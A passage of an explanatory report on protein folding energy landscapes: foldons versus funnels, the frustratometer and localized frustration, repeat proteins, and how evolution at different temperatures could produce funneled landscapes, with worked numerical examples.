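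Bustamante and colleagues take the fact that permutants still fold as evidence for foldons. If the cut leaves the foldons intact, they can still form and assemble through the same intermediates. The funnel account also predicts that permutants fold, because the native contacts remain favourable, but it allows the chain to form them in another order, so the two accounts differ over whether the route changes.

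Permuting the chain of the ribosomal protein S6, so that its segments come in a different order, changes the transition state for folding. *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins* describes experiments by Mikael Oliveberg and co-workers in which the normal protein had a diffuse transition state, with partial structure throughout. In one permutant, the structure was concentrated in one region, and in others it was concentrated elsewhere. These results are hard to reconcile with a folding order fixed by the native structure.

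Oliveberg's group nevertheless interpreted S6 in terms of foldons. *What lessons can be learned from studying the folding of homologous proteins?* describes proteins of this type as having two overlapping foldons that share a strand, either of which can form first. Chymotrypsin inhibitor 2 has only one foldon, and joining its ends doesn't change its transition state. The S6 permutants are therefore evidence against a fixed folding order in S6, but not against foldons.

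Experiments on permutants also don't measure how often the normal protein uses the alternative route, because a permutant can turn a negligible route into the main one. If a route carries one molecule in a thousand, lowering its barrier by 7 kT relative to the main route is enough to make the two equally common.

### Two short descriptions and the measurements that could separate them

Both accounts reduce folding to very few variables. For cytochrome c, assigning each of the 104 residues to one of five foldons takes at most about 240 bits, and listing the order in which the foldons form takes another 7. A single integer from 0 to 5 then records how far a molecule has folded. Like Q, this description depends on the native structure, since foldons are pieces of it.

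A foldon count changes in steps and, unlike Q, specifies which parts have formed. But a fixed order would make Q a better coordinate, because chains with the same Q would then have similar structures, so the success of Q in simulations is not evidence against foldons. The evidence from simulations and experiments also comes mostly from different proteins. The atomic simulations covered chains long enough for only one to four foldons, while the main exchange experiments used proteins of more than 100 residues.

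Rollins and Dill (2014), in *General Mechanism of Two-State Protein Folding Kinetics*, combine the accounts in a "Foldon Funnel Model", in which helices and strands form one after another and contacts between them provide stability. The remaining disagreement is over how many folding orders a given protein uses and what share of its molecules follows each.

Hydrogen exchange could help measure the share of molecules that follows each route. If a protein is cut into fragments before weighing, we can't tell which fragments came from the same molecule. This matters little when one foldon finishes forming in every molecule before the next begins, but it matters for ribonuclease H, whose second and third foldons form at similar rates. Weighing the protein whole avoids the problem. Suppose one foldon protects 15 deuterium atoms and another protects 25. If they always formed in the same order, all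 molecules with only one of the two formed would have the same number of protected deuterium atoms. If either could form first, some would have 15 and others 25, and the two groups would appear as separate mass peaks if the peaks were narrow enough.

Pulling experiments offer another test. A researcher attaches the ends of one molecule to tiny beads, holds them with lasers and measures how fast the protein unfolds at each force f. With two unfolding routes, the total rate is

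k(f) = k₁ e^(f x₁/kT) + k₂ e^(f x₂/kT),

where k₁ and k₂ are the rates without force, and x₁ and x₂ are the distances the molecule must stretch to reach each barrier. On a plot of log k against force, each route alone gives a straight line. Their sum bends upwards where the second route takes over. Zhuravlev, Hinczewski and colleagues, in *Reply to Alberti*, defend their proof that such an upward bend requires a landscape with more than one dimension. The src SH3 domain shows this bend. *Force dependent switch in protein unfolding pathways and transition state movements* reports that a single mutation moves it to a lower force.

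The bend shows that a second route exists, but that route may matter only under force. If k₁ is 1 per second, k₂ is 0.001 per second, and the distances are 0.2 and 1 nanometre, the second route becomes the faster one above about 35 piconewtons. Without force, only 0.1% of the molecules take it.

Following one molecule through repeated folding is a more direct test. Bustamante and colleagues want to know whether its intermediates are always the same, whether they lie on the way to the native state and whether they always appear in the same order. Some experiments come close to answering these questions. Lapidus's *The Road Less Traveled in Protein Folding* describes pulling experiments on the enzyme SOD1 that revealed seven intermediates, most of which a molecule could skip. For another enzyme, adenylate kinase, an analysis that assumed six states found seven routes. The most common route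 passed through all six states in order and dominated at higher denaturant concentrations. An experiment under strongly denaturing conditions could therefore make folding look more orderly than it is in a cell.

For small two-state proteins, the decisive evidence would come from the crossings between the unfolded and folded states, which last only microseconds. Chung and Eaton (2017), in *Protein Folding Transition Path Times from Single Molecule FRET*, used single-molecule fluorescence to measure the average duration of a crossing, but not the order in which structure forms during it. According to *When fast is better*, observing that order would require a method that combines single-molecule sensitivity, sub-microsecond timing and atomic resolution.

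## Frustration that remains in natural proteins

A protein can fold reliably even if some of its native contacts are unfavourable. Minimal frustration concerns the total energy of the native state, so very good contacts in one part of the molecule can make up for bad ones elsewhere. The ratio Tf/Tg and the fraction of native contacts, Q, describe the whole chain, so they cannot be used to locate the bad contacts.

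### The frustratometer

Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues (2007), in *Localizing frustration in native proteins and protein assemblies*, introduced a way to find them, which is now a program called the frustratometer. It needs a known native structure and an energy function, a formula that gives the energy of any sequence in any structure. The usual one treats each residue as a single unit and counts direct contacts, contacts through a layer of water, and how deeply each residue is buried. The calculation has five steps:

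1. Choose two residues that are in contact.
2. Replace both with amino acids picked at random, in proportion to how common each kind is in that protein, and leave the rest of the structure unchanged.
3. Recalculate the energy of the whole protein, because the two residues also interact with other neighbours.
4. Repeat this to get 1,000 altered versions, called decoys.
5. Compare the native energy with the decoy energies, using a Z-score called the frustration index:

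index = (average decoy energy − native energy) / standard deviation of the decoy energies.

A contact with an index of 0.78 or more counts as minimally frustrated, and one with an index of −1 or less as highly frustrated. Contacts in between are neutral.

In an example with invented numbers, a contact has a native energy of −4 and is compared with only five decoys, whose energies are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The decoys have an average energy of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the index is 2/1.41, or 1.4. The contact is minimally frustrated, even though one decoy has the same energy as the native pair. With a native energy of −2.5, the index would be 0.35, which is neutral. With a native energy of 0, it would be −1.4, and four of the five decoys would make the protein more stable.

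The sign of the index varies between papers. The 2013 review by Ferreiro and colleagues reverses the subtraction, although its cut-offs only work with the order given above. *A geometric criterion links HIV-1 capsid topography to its biophysical properties* uses the same cut-offs and sign as this report. In *Frustration Dynamics and Electron-Transfer Reorganization Energies in Wild-Type and Mutant Azurins*, however, a negative index means a favourable contact.

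The cut-offs are partly conventional. The value of 0.78 comes from the estimated entropy of 0.6 k per residue in a misfolded chain, and is close to √0.6. But the formula given earlier for a random chain's lowest energy, ΔE√(2S₀), would put the cut-off for two residues at about 1.55, so fewer contacts would qualify. A stricter requirement in the 2007 paper, based on a Tf/Tg of 1.6, gave only mildly different results.

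Contacts with modest indices can together produce a stable fold. Suppose that the 140 native contacts of the SH3 model described earlier contributed independently and with equal spread, although real contacts share residues and so are not independent. Their average advantages would add in full, while the spread of the total would grow only by a factor of √140, or about 12. An average index of 0.8 would then give the whole protein a Z-score of about 9.5, close to what the 60-residue example needs for a Tf/Tg of 1.6. The best conformation of a random chain of that size, with a Z-score of 8.5, would have an average index of about 0.7. Because these averages are so close, the index is better at comparing parts of one protein than at showing that the whole protein is minimally frustrated.

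The procedure above gives the mutational index. A second version, the configurational index, also randomises the distance between the two residues and how deeply they are buried. It compares the native contact with those the chain might form in misfolded compact structures.

### What the surveys found

The 2007 survey covered 314 single protein domains and gave these shares:

| Contacts | Minimally frustrated | Neutral | Highly frustrated |
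|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, mutational index | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Through water, mutational index | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| All, mutational index | about 40% | about 50% | about 10% |
| All, configurational index | 35% | 55% | 10% |

*Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (Parra, Komives and colleagues, 2025) still gives 40%, 50% and 10%, but it takes these figures from the 2007 survey rather than from a new measurement. *On the role of frustration in the energy landscapes of allosteric proteins* (Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues, 2011) reports a separate count for allosteric proteins, which change their behaviour at one site when a molecule binds at another, often by changing shape. In 23 pairs of structures, each pair showing two forms of a protein or of close relatives, about 40% of contacts were minimally frustrated and about 10% highly frustrated.

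Minimally frustrated contacts form a connected network through the core of a typical protein. Highly frustrated contacts cluster on the surface, often near binding sites. In the 2007 survey, about 25% of the contacts near the binding site were less frustrated in the complex than in the separated proteins, and about 7% were more frustrated.

Regions that move are also rich in highly frustrated contacts. In the allosteric survey, these contacts were concentrated within about 5 ångströms of the residues whose surroundings differed between a protein's two forms. The enzyme adenylate kinase, which opens and closes as it works, has its hinges in highly frustrated regions. But a protein can change shape without local frustration. Haemoglobin's subunits rotate against each other between two arrangements, and the contacts between them are not highly frustrated in either.

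Some frustrated patches have no known role. They may bind partners that nobody has identified, or be harmless leftovers. The surveys show that frustration and function often occur together, but not that every frustrated patch has a function.

### How far the results depend on the energy function

An error in the energy function can make a good contact look frustrated. In 2013 Ferreiro and colleagues warned that their energy function probably overstates frustration, and advised readers to take very high frustration values seriously but not modest differences. Its developers had also adjusted its parameters to make the landscapes of known proteins as funneled as possible, so some of the agreement with minimal frustration results from that adjustment.

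*Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* repeated the analysis with Rosetta, an energy function that represents every atom. The same 314 domains again had a minimally frustrated core and frustrated clusters on the surface. Frustrated contacts were again common near moving regions, and also around the catalytic sites of 907 enzymes. But at the interfaces between proteins, only 14.2% of contacts were minimally frustrated with Rosetta, compared with 26.0% with the simpler function. Most of the difference came from contacts through water, which this version of Rosetta handles poorly. The location of frustrated contacts is therefore a more reliable result than their exact percentage.

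Laboratory measurements provide a check that does not rely on either function. In *Local energetic frustration conservation in protein families and superfamilies*, Freiberger, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2023) calculated how consistently each position in a protein family keeps the same level of frustration. They compared this with measurements of how mutations affect a protein's abundance in cells, which depends on its stability. Mutations tended to do more damage at positions with more consistent frustration, with correlations of −0.79 for an SH3 domain and −0.82 for a PDZ domain, both small binding modules. Measuring only how little the amino acid varied gave weaker correlations of −0.63 and −0.69.

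### Why function conflicts with folding

A residue that helps a protein function may be poorly suited to stabilizing its folded structure. To bind a partner, a protein needs a surface that matches the partner's, which restricts the amino acids that can go there. Other amino acids at those positions might make the unbound protein more stable. An enzyme also has to hold particular chemical groups close to the molecule it acts on, even if those groups fit badly with their neighbours.

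KRAS, a protein that relays growth signals in cells, shows the conflict at a single position. It has to bind a small molecule called a nucleotide, and the lysine at position 117 is one of seven conserved residues that touch the nucleotide. Freiberger and colleagues found that this was the only position in KRAS that was consistently highly frustrated across a curated set of 36 related proteins. In the laboratory measurements, most mutations at position 117 made the protein more stable. If only stability mattered, evolution would probably have replaced the lysine.

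The calculation alone would be weaker evidence, because the energy function leaves out the nucleotide. A lysine that fits the nucleotide well will look frustrated if the nucleotide is missing. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* used Rosetta, which can include such molecules, to examine more than 700 proteins and found that binding pockets were frustrated when empty and much less so when filled. Much of this frustration in the isolated protein disappears when the protein binds a molecule as part of its function.

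No position in the SH3 or PDZ domains was consistently highly frustrated. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that members of these families bind different partners through different residues, so averaging over a family hides the frustration of each member.

Functional conflicts can also affect how a protein folds. Im7, a small protein that has to bind a bacterial toxin quickly, folds through an intermediate with some non-native structure. Gianni and colleagues attribute such intermediates to local competition between folding and function, on a landscape that still leads to the native state.

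### Repeat proteins

Local differences in stability can also change the order in which a protein folds. The effect is easiest to see in repeat proteins, which consist of similar stretches of 20 to 40 residues stacked in a row. Each repeat touches only the repeats next to it. Ferreiro, Walczak and colleagues (2008), in *The Energy Landscapes of Repeat-Containing Proteins*, therefore treat each repeat as a unit that is either folded or unfolded. If folding repeat i on its own costs a free energy gᵢ, and each pair of folded neighbours gains J, then

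F = (sum of gᵢ over the folded repeats) − J × (number of folded neighbouring pairs).

Suppose a protein has three repeats with g = 4 kT each and J = 6 kT. The fully folded protein has F = 12 − 12 = 0, so it is as stable as the unfolded one. A single folded repeat has F = 4 kT, and two folded neighbours have F = 2 kT, whether they are repeats 1 and 2 or repeats 2 and 3. If repeat 1 becomes more stable by 1.5 kT and repeat 3 less stable by the same amount, F for the fully folded protein is still 0, but it is now 0.5 kT for the first pair and 3.5 kT for the second. The form with repeats 1 and 2 folded becomes about 20 times (e³) more common than the other, and most molecules will fold through it, although Q is about the same for both forms.

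Contacts between distant parts of the chain make a globular protein's overall fold less sensitive to such small changes. Repeat proteins are more sensitive because one weak link can interrupt folding along the whole row of repeats.

In *Resolving the fine structure in the energy landscapes of repeat proteins* (2022), Sanches, Parra and colleagues simulated proteins of the ankyrin family, whose repeats have about 33 residues. They used a Gō-type model, so the funnel was built in. In a designed protein with three repeats, chains near the barrier had either repeats 1 and 2 or repeats 2 and 3 partly folded. The two kinds of structure had nearly the same Q, but ordinary simulations followed only the route through repeats 1 and 2.

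With four repeats, there were again two groups of partly folded structures. Sanches and colleagues started new simulations from each group at several temperatures, and 76% of the simulations from one group reached the native state, compared with 37% from the other. Averaging the structures at each Q combined the two groups, so some repeats falsely appeared to fold, partly unfold and then fold again.

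These preferences came from the proteins' shapes, since the model has no unfavourable native contacts. Sanches and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a repeat protein's folding route by stabilising or destabilising parts of its row of repeats.

The third protein they simulated, IκBα, is a natural protein with six repeats. It controls NFκB, a protein that switches on immune genes, and is only partly folded until it binds NFκB. In the simulations, it had an intermediate with two of the six repeats folded. According to Parra and colleagues, IκBα can strip NFκB from DNA, which involves its fifth and sixth repeats folding and rearranging. A mutant that could not strip NFκB from DNA showed that the rate of stripping controls how fast NFκB leaves the cell nucleus, so which repeats are folded affects how the cell regulates NFκB.

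### What a global coordinate leaves out

Q can describe folding well yet barely change when a protein's function changes. In the allosteric survey, Ferreiro and colleagues found that about 80% of contacts were present in both forms of a protein and about 10% were unique to each form. If one form is the reference for Q, a protein that has switched to the other keeps about 80 of the 90 reference contacts, so its Q is about 0.89. The folded ankyrin proteins in the simulations had a Q of 0.8 to 0.85 without switching. Thermal motion alone can thus change Q by more than the switch does.

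A few frustrated contacts hardly affect how well a global coordinate describes folding, but they can still determine where the protein bends or what it binds. A description that includes them must identify them individually. For the SH3 model, labelling all 140 native contacts as minimally frustrated, neutral or highly frustrated would take about 190 bits if the three classes occur in their average proportions, compared with about 650 bits for the contact map. The labels would show where the protein is likely to move or bind, but not how it moves or what it binds.

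## How selection could produce funneled landscapes

Natural proteins keep a few conflicts where their function depends on them, but overall they have far fewer than random chains. Energy landscape theory credits evolution with removing the rest. A cell gains nothing from a funnel as such, only from proteins that do their jobs, so this claim needs a mechanism. There are at least four candidates:

- Evolution selected directly for fast and reliable folding.
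- Evolution selected for function, and good folding came with it because a protein usually has to fold in order to work.
- Selection for function produces funnels only when heat keeps disturbing the protein, so that a working structure has to survive the disturbance.
- Evolution did not select for simplicity. More sequences fold into simple structures, so random mutations reach those structures more often.

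All four could be partly true. They make different predictions about proteins that never evolved, and about simulated evolution at different temperatures.

### Selection for fast folding

Selecting sequences directly for fast folding can work in a model. In *Evolution-like selection of fast-folding model proteins*, Gutin, Abkevich and Shakhnovich (1995) used an algorithm to select 27-residue lattice chains that fold rapidly into a chosen conformation. The selected chains folded about 100 times faster than the nearly random starting sequence, and their native states were also much more stable.

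*Evolutionary Optimization of Protein Folding* proposes that selection of this kind could explain the funnel. But natural folding times range from microseconds to hours, so if evolution has optimised folding speed, it has done so very unevenly. Caetano-Anollés, Aziz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing protein and proteome history with chronologies and networks*, report that folding speed rose between 3.8 and 1.5 billion years ago, then fell after proteins with several domains arose. They inferred this history from modern genomes and structures. They also describe a more direct measurement, in which modern and reconstructed ancient thioredoxins folded at similar rates but unfolded at rates that differed about a thousandfold. In that family, evolution seems to have changed how long the protein stays folded much more than how fast it folds.

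Designed proteins provide a cleaner test. Scalley-Kim and Baker (2004), in *Characterization of the Folding Energy Landscapes of Computer Generated Proteins*, studied four natural structures for which a computer program had chosen new sequences. The program starts with random amino acids on the natural backbone and changes one position at a time. It searches for the sequence with the lowest energy in that structure, without taking into account how the chain folds.

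The table compares each natural protein with its redesign. The midpoint is the concentration of denaturant at which the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. Comparing rates there removes the effect of overall stability.

| Protein | Stability, natural / redesigned (kcal/mol) | Folding rate without denaturant, natural / redesigned (per second) | Rate at the midpoint, natural / redesigned (per second) |
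|---|---|---|---|
| Acylphosphatase | 5.1 / 5.4 | 0.2 / 22,000 | 0.0009 / 26 |
| Procarboxypeptidase | 3.0 / 11.8 | 408 / 51,000 | 35 / 14 |
| Protein L | 4.6 / 5.1 | 61 / 555 | 0.3 / 52 |
| src SH3 domain | 4.1 / 1.3 | 57 / 6.8 | 1.6 / 16 |

At the midpoint, three of the four redesigned proteins have faster kinetics than their natural counterparts, by factors of about 10 to 30,000. These midpoint rates don't depend on long extrapolations, unlike the fastest rates without denaturant, which were too fast for the instrument to follow. Natural selection has clearly not pushed the natural proteins to their maximum speed. It could still impose a minimum speed, since a protein that took days to fold would be of little use to most cells.

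The program selected only for the depth of the native state, but all four redesigned proteins still folded in a way that fits a two-state model. This agrees with the earlier argument that a deep native state usually comes with a slope leading to it, if its energy is a sum over many contacts. However, the four proteins retained some evolutionary history, since they had natural backbones and the new SH3 sequence kept 86% of the natural amino acids in its core.

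### A protein without ancestors

In *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues (2003) designed Top7, a 93-residue protein whose sequence and fold were both unknown in nature. Its crystal structure matched their model to within 1.2 ångströms. According to Rockefeller University Press' *Evolving folding*, Top7 was a stricter test than earlier redesigned proteins. Those had also folded quickly, but they copied natural structures, which might themselves be products of selection for simple folding.

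Top7 does not fold simply. Scalley-Kim and Baker found that its folding fitted a single exponential at high concentrations of denaturant. Below 4 moles per litre, two phases appeared, with rates of about 6 and 0.8 per second, and neither rate changed as they diluted the denaturant further. Quadrupling the protein concentration had no effect, so clumping was probably not the cause. Natural proteins of this size almost never fold this way.

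*The highly cooperative folding of small naturally occurring proteins* (2007), by Alexander Watters, David Baker and colleagues, reports that Top7 folds in at least three phases, has a non-native conformation that is stable at equilibrium, and contains several fragments that are stable on their own. Watters and colleagues conclude that smooth landscapes and cooperative folding are products of natural selection, not general properties of chains with a unique stable structure.

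Partly folded proteins expose sticky surfaces and can clump together or bind to the wrong partners. Scalley-Kim and Baker suggest that evolution would therefore select against sequences whose partly folded forms are stable, whereas the design program does not account for those forms.

Other explanations are possible. Top7 is extremely stable, at about 13 kcal/mol, so pieces of it may be stable too. The redesigned procarboxypeptidase is almost as stable and fits a two-state model, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it probably folds too fast for the instrument to measure in the conditions where Top7 shows its extra phases. The design program also adds up energies pair by pair, so it leaves out the cooperative effects that sharpen folding. Or perhaps no sequence can fold cooperatively into Top7's shape. Scalley-Kim and Baker call their conclusions tentative because the few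 designed proteins examined by then behaved very differently from one another. Top7 shows that a small protein can have a stable native state without a simple landscape, but one protein cannot show how often this happens.

### Selection for function

If evolution didn't select for speed, it may have produced proteins that fold well while selecting for something else. Saito, Sasai and Yomo tested this in 1997 with a model protein that resembled a spin glass. They rewarded sequences only for a prescribed local arrangement at an active site, the part of an enzyme that does its chemical work. According to *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations* (Maruyama and Kikuchi, 2026), the whole model protein became ordered. One configuration came to dominate, its energy fell further below that of its competitors, and the folding routes converged.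 Nagao, Terada and colleagues later explored the same scenario to study how early evolution had shaped folding mechanisms (*Correlation between evolutionary structural development and protein folding*, 2005).

Reconstructed proteins suggest that function and folding are hard to separate in practice. In *De Novo Evolutionary Emergence of a Symmetrical Protein*, Smock, Yadid and colleagues (2016) retraced the evolution of propeller-shaped proteins that bind sugars. They reconstructed ancestral pieces of 47 residues, several of which assemble to form a propeller, and followed the duplications that joined the pieces into one chain. At every stage, function improved mainly because the proteins folded more efficiently. A sequence that folds more efficiently gives the cell more working protein, so selection for function can also select for folding.

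This still doesn't explain why the whole landscape should slope towards the native state. Function requires the right arrangement at the active site, and a chain with a rugged landscape could have that arrangement in its lowest-energy conformation.

### Evolution at different temperatures

Sakata, Hukushima and Kaneko (2008), in *Funnel landscape and mutational robustness as a result of evolution*, evolved a model at different temperatures. The model has 15 magnetic spins and 105 interactions between them. Each interaction favors two spins pointing either the same way or opposite ways. The interactions represent genes and can mutate. Fitness is the probability that three chosen spins point the same way.

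Evolution at very low temperature produced interactions that favoured the target but left frustration around it, and spins that started from random arrangements often became trapped. Evolution at an intermediate temperature removed the frustration around the three target spins, and spins that started randomly then reached the target quickly. Sakata and colleagues ran these random-start trials at the same very low temperature, so the difference came from the evolved interactions. When the temperature during evolution was too high, the spins did not adapt.

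The interactions that had evolved at an intermediate temperature also withstood more mutations. Their fitness stayed the same until the share of altered interactions passed a threshold, while the fitness of those evolved at low temperature fell with the first alterations. Some frustration remained among the other spins, which *A statistical-mechanical study of evolution of robustness in noisy environment* (2009) notes can make the landscape rugged far from the target. *Evolution of Robustness to Noise and Mutation in Gene Expression Dynamics* describes a similar contrast in model gene networks, which evolve smooth landscapes under strong noise and rugged ones under weak noise.

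Spins have no chain to fold, so Maruyama and Kikuchi repeated the comparison with a chain of 20 residues on a flat square lattice. There are four kinds of residue, two oily and two polar, and each contact has an energy between −3.5 and 0. The active site consists of two exposed polar residues supported by an oily pair. It can form anywhere along the chain. A sequence's fitness at temperature T is the probability that the active site is present at equilibrium:

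f(T) = (sum of e^(−E/T) over conformations with the active site) / (sum of e^(−E/T) over all conformations).

This formula has no term for a native state or folding. Maruyama and Kikuchi identified each sequence's native state, its lowest-energy conformation, only afterwards. They then counted native contacts in the other conformations and plotted energy and free energy against that number.

There are about 10¹² possible sequences, and very fit ones may be too rare to turn up in a random sample. Maruyama and Kikuchi therefore used a sampling method that visits all levels of fitness about equally often and tracks how rare each level is. High fitness was common at T = 0.1 but very rare at T = 1.0, where no sequence exceeded 0.758. At T = 1.4, the best sequences reached only about 0.4 because heat disrupted the active site too often.

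The fittest sequences at T = 1.0 had funneled energy landscapes. Their energy fell overall as native contacts formed, and the low-energy conformations that resembled the native state were also the ones with the active site. The free-energy profiles of the ten fittest sequences nearly coincided, each with a barrier between a folded and an unfolded valley. The fittest sequence had a folding temperature of about 1.23, so it had evolved at 81% of its folding temperature.

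At T = 0.1, Maruyama and Kikuchi examined the fittest sequences with f below 0.9, because evolution would rarely find the maximum. The energies of these sequences had no common trend towards the native state, and their free-energy profiles were rugged and differed between sequences.

The native structures differed just as sharply between the two temperatures. At T = 1.0, the 1,000 fittest sequences formed 500 patterns when each sequence and its reversal were counted as one. The native structures of these patterns fell into only four classes, containing 243, 170, 62 and 25 patterns, and three of the classes were the same fold shifted along the chain. At T = 0.1, a sample of 200 sequences gave 187 patterns, each with a different native structure.

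### Why heat turns a local demand into a global one

A simple calculation shows why temperature matters so much. Suppose a chain has one conformation with the active site and 1,000 without it, all of which lie an energy Δ higher. Its fitness is

f = 1 / (1 + 1,000 e^(−Δ/T)),

and a fitness of 0.75 requires Δ = T ln 3,000, or about 8T.

At T = 0.1, the gap has to be only 0.8, which is about what a single weak contact between an oily and a polar residue contributes in the lattice model. Almost any chain whose lowest-energy conformation contains the active site can meet this requirement. At T = 1.0, the gap has to be 8, which is more than the combined energy of two of the strongest contacts. The active site cannot provide that much energy, so contacts elsewhere in the chain have to contribute. They also have to favour the conformation with the active site over all 1,000 competitors at once,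 so few of them can conflict with each other.

A golf-course landscape would also satisfy this calculation, but when the energy gap comes from many contacts, the energy falls gradually as those contacts form. Low-energy conformations reduce fitness if they lack the active site, so selection acts against traps. It does not act against the lower part of the funnel, because near-native conformations that keep the active site can have low energies without reducing fitness.

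### Limits of the lattice model

Maruyama and Kikuchi list the main limits of their study. The chain is short and two-dimensional, has no realistic helices or strands, and uses four kinds of residue instead of twenty. They tested one active site. Their statement that selection at a suitable temperature "necessarily" produces a funnel therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Maruyama and Kikuchi also did not simulate folding. Their fitness formula assumes equilibrium, which a chain with a rugged landscape might take too long to reach. The low-temperature sequences would then work less well than their fitness suggests. To save time, they included only compact conformations with 9 to 12 contacts in the formula. When they included every conformation for the fittest sequence, its folding temperature fell slightly, from 1.265 to 1.231, and its profile hardly changed.

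The two temperatures are imperfectly matched because the sequences from T = 1.0 are the best available, while those from T = 0.1 come from below the top. Near the low-temperature maximum, free energy does fall overall as native contacts increase, but the profiles stay rugged and 200 sequences still have 107 native structures among them. Each free-energy profile is also divided by its temperature, which magnifies every energy difference tenfold at T = 0.1. The energies are better evidence because they are plotted without this scaling.

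It is less certain whether ordinary evolution would reach the funneled sequences. Maruyama and Kikuchi ran 40 simulations at T = 1.0, each with 1,000 sequences evolving for 1,000 generations. Two runs found the fittest sequence, and the rest levelled off at or below its fitness. Maruyama and Kikuchi do not describe the landscapes of the sequences on those lower plateaus, which would better indicate what evolution typically produces.

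The cold case is also unrealistic for life. If T = 1.0 stands for 310 kelvin, roughly body temperature, T = 0.1 stands for 31 kelvin. The cold case isolates the effect of heat and shows that selection for function alone does not produce funnels in this model. Real proteins have always worked in warm surroundings, so their evolution would have had the necessary thermal noise.

### The selection temperature

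Families of natural sequences contain evidence of how strongly evolution has favoured a low native energy. Bastolla (2014), in *Detecting Selection on Protein Stability through Statistical Mechanical Models*, describes protein evolution as statistical mechanics in the space of sequences, by analogy with folding, which takes place in the space of structures. Members of a protein family have nearly the same structure but different sequences. If E is a sequence's energy in that structure, its probability of appearing in the family can be written as proportional to

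e^(−E/Tsel),

where Tsel is the selection temperature. A low value means that evolution has kept only sequences with very low native energies. An infinite value would mean that native energy made no difference.

The random energy model relates Tsel to the folding and glass temperatures. For random sequences, the energy in a given structure follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ΔE. Multiplying this distribution by e^(−E/Tsel) moves its peak to −ΔE²/Tsel, so the native state of a typical selected sequence has a depth of

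δE = ΔE²/Tsel.

The earlier condition for folding was δE = TfS₀ + ΔE²/2Tf, and the definition of the glass temperature gives S₀ = ΔE²/2Tg². Combining the three equations gives

2/(Tf Tsel) = 1/Tg² + 1/Tf².

The table gives the result for a protein that melts at 60 °C, or 333 kelvin.

| Tf/Tg | Tsel/Tf | Tsel (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 333 |
| 1.3 | 0.74 | 248 |
| 1.6 | 0.56 | 187 |
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 133 |

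A selection temperature below the folding temperature therefore implies that Tf/Tg exceeds 1, which is the condition for minimal frustration. At a selection temperature of 187 kelvin, a mutation that raised the native energy by 1 kcal/mol would make a sequence about 15 times rarer in its family.

In 2014, Morcos and co-workers estimated selection temperatures for several protein families by comparing how unusual a sequence was, judged by the statistics of its family, with its calculated folding energy. The selection temperature was well below the folding temperature in every family. Gianni and colleagues also report that the statistics of random mutation and selection agree quantitatively with a highly funneled landscape.

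These estimates depend on the energy function, and members of a family resemble one another partly because they share ancestors. The selection temperature also measures only the strength of selection, so it would be low whether evolution had favoured fast folding, working active sites or proteins that do not clump.

### How common are good folders without selection?

The random energy model also gives a rough estimate of how many random sequences would be minimally frustrated by chance. For the 60-residue protein used earlier, a Tf/Tg of 1.6 requires a native state 11% deeper than a random chain's typical lowest state. About one random sequence in 100,000 would have a state that deep. For a protein twice as long, about one in a billion would. These estimates are generous because they are based on the assumption that every random chain collapses and forms as much helix as a natural protein,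 but such sequences would still be far from impossible to find.

In *Protein Folding Absent Selection* (2011), LaBean, Butt and colleagues made 71-residue proteins with random sequences and roughly the amino acid composition of natural proteins. Compact shapes, helices or strands, and cooperative unfolding were all common. Scalley-Kim and Baker, by contrast, wrote that only an "infinitesimally small fraction" of random sequences have a stable, discrete structure. The two claims may not conflict, since a chain can be compact, contain helices and melt fairly sharply without settling into one structure. LaBean and colleagues measured average properties of this kind, so their results count more against the idea that collapse requires selection than against minimal frustration.

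*In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* concludes that simulated evolution reaches simple, stable folds from random sequences relatively easily. The simulations relied on structure-prediction programs that were trained on natural proteins, so they may predict natural-looking folds too readily for unnatural sequences.

### Designability

A structure's designability is the number of sequences that fold into it. A six-bead chain that fills a two-by-three rectangle is small enough to work out by hand. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, the chain can take four shapes: a hairpin, a zigzag, and a hook, which counts as two shapes because it can start from either end of the chain. Each bead is either oily or not, which gives 64 sequences, and each contact between two oily beads lowers the energy by 1.

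| Shape | Beads in contact | Sequences with this shape as their only lowest-energy state |
|---|---|---|
| Hairpin | 1–6 and 2–5 | 9 |
| Hook | 1–4 and 1–6 | 3 |
| Reversed hook | 1–6 and 3–6 | 3 |
| Zigzag | 1–4 and 3–6 | 0 |

The zigzag is never the only lowest-energy shape, because any sequence that stabilises it gives at least one of the hooks the same energy. If evolution were a random draw from the 15 sequences that have a single lowest-energy shape, it would produce the hairpin 60% of the time, even with no selection for hairpins.

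In 1996 Li, Helling, Tang and Wingreen did this count for 27-bead chains folded into cubes. A few shapes had far more sequences than the rest. Those shapes showed regular, protein-like patterns, and their sequences tended to have larger energy gaps and to keep their structure after mutations. Some features of natural proteins could therefore come from how many sequences each shape has, without any selection for simple folding.

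Designability explains which structures are common among the sequences that fold, but not why natural sequences fold. In the six-bead example, 49 of the 64 sequences have no single lowest-energy shape, so selection is still needed to remove them.

Among the cold sequences of Maruyama and Kikuchi, the 187 patterns form 17,391 pairs, and no pair has the same native structure. If a few highly designable structures had dominated, some pairs would have matched, so the sequences probably spread over thousands of structures. In this model, the number of sequences that fold to each structure does not explain the small number of folds at T = 1.0. Designability may still determine which folds appear there, because sequences need a large energy gap at that temperature and few structures may allow any sequence to have one.

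Johnston and co-workers made a more general argument in 2022 about maps from genes to biological forms. If K is the length of the shortest description of a form, the probability that random mutations produce it has an upper limit of about

2^(−aK − b),

where a and b are constants for the map. A form that requires 8 particular bits of a 20-bit genome appears in one random genome in 256, while a form that requires 16 bits appears in one in 65,536. Natural selection can act only on forms that mutation has produced, so it will meet simple ones more often. Johnston and co-workers found this bias in models of RNA structure and in the symmetry of protein complexes. (Maps from a neural network's weights to its behaviour may have a similar bias, which is a separate question.)

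This kind of simplicity is a property of the finished structure. A symmetric protein has a short description because one part specifies the others, but its chain may still fold in a complicated way. Ferreiro and colleagues point out that symmetry can frustrate folding, and the misaligned helices of the designed protein α3D may be an example. A bias towards simple structures could therefore make some proteins' folding harder to describe, unless selection also removed the misfolded forms.

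## Two ways to compare a protein with a trained network

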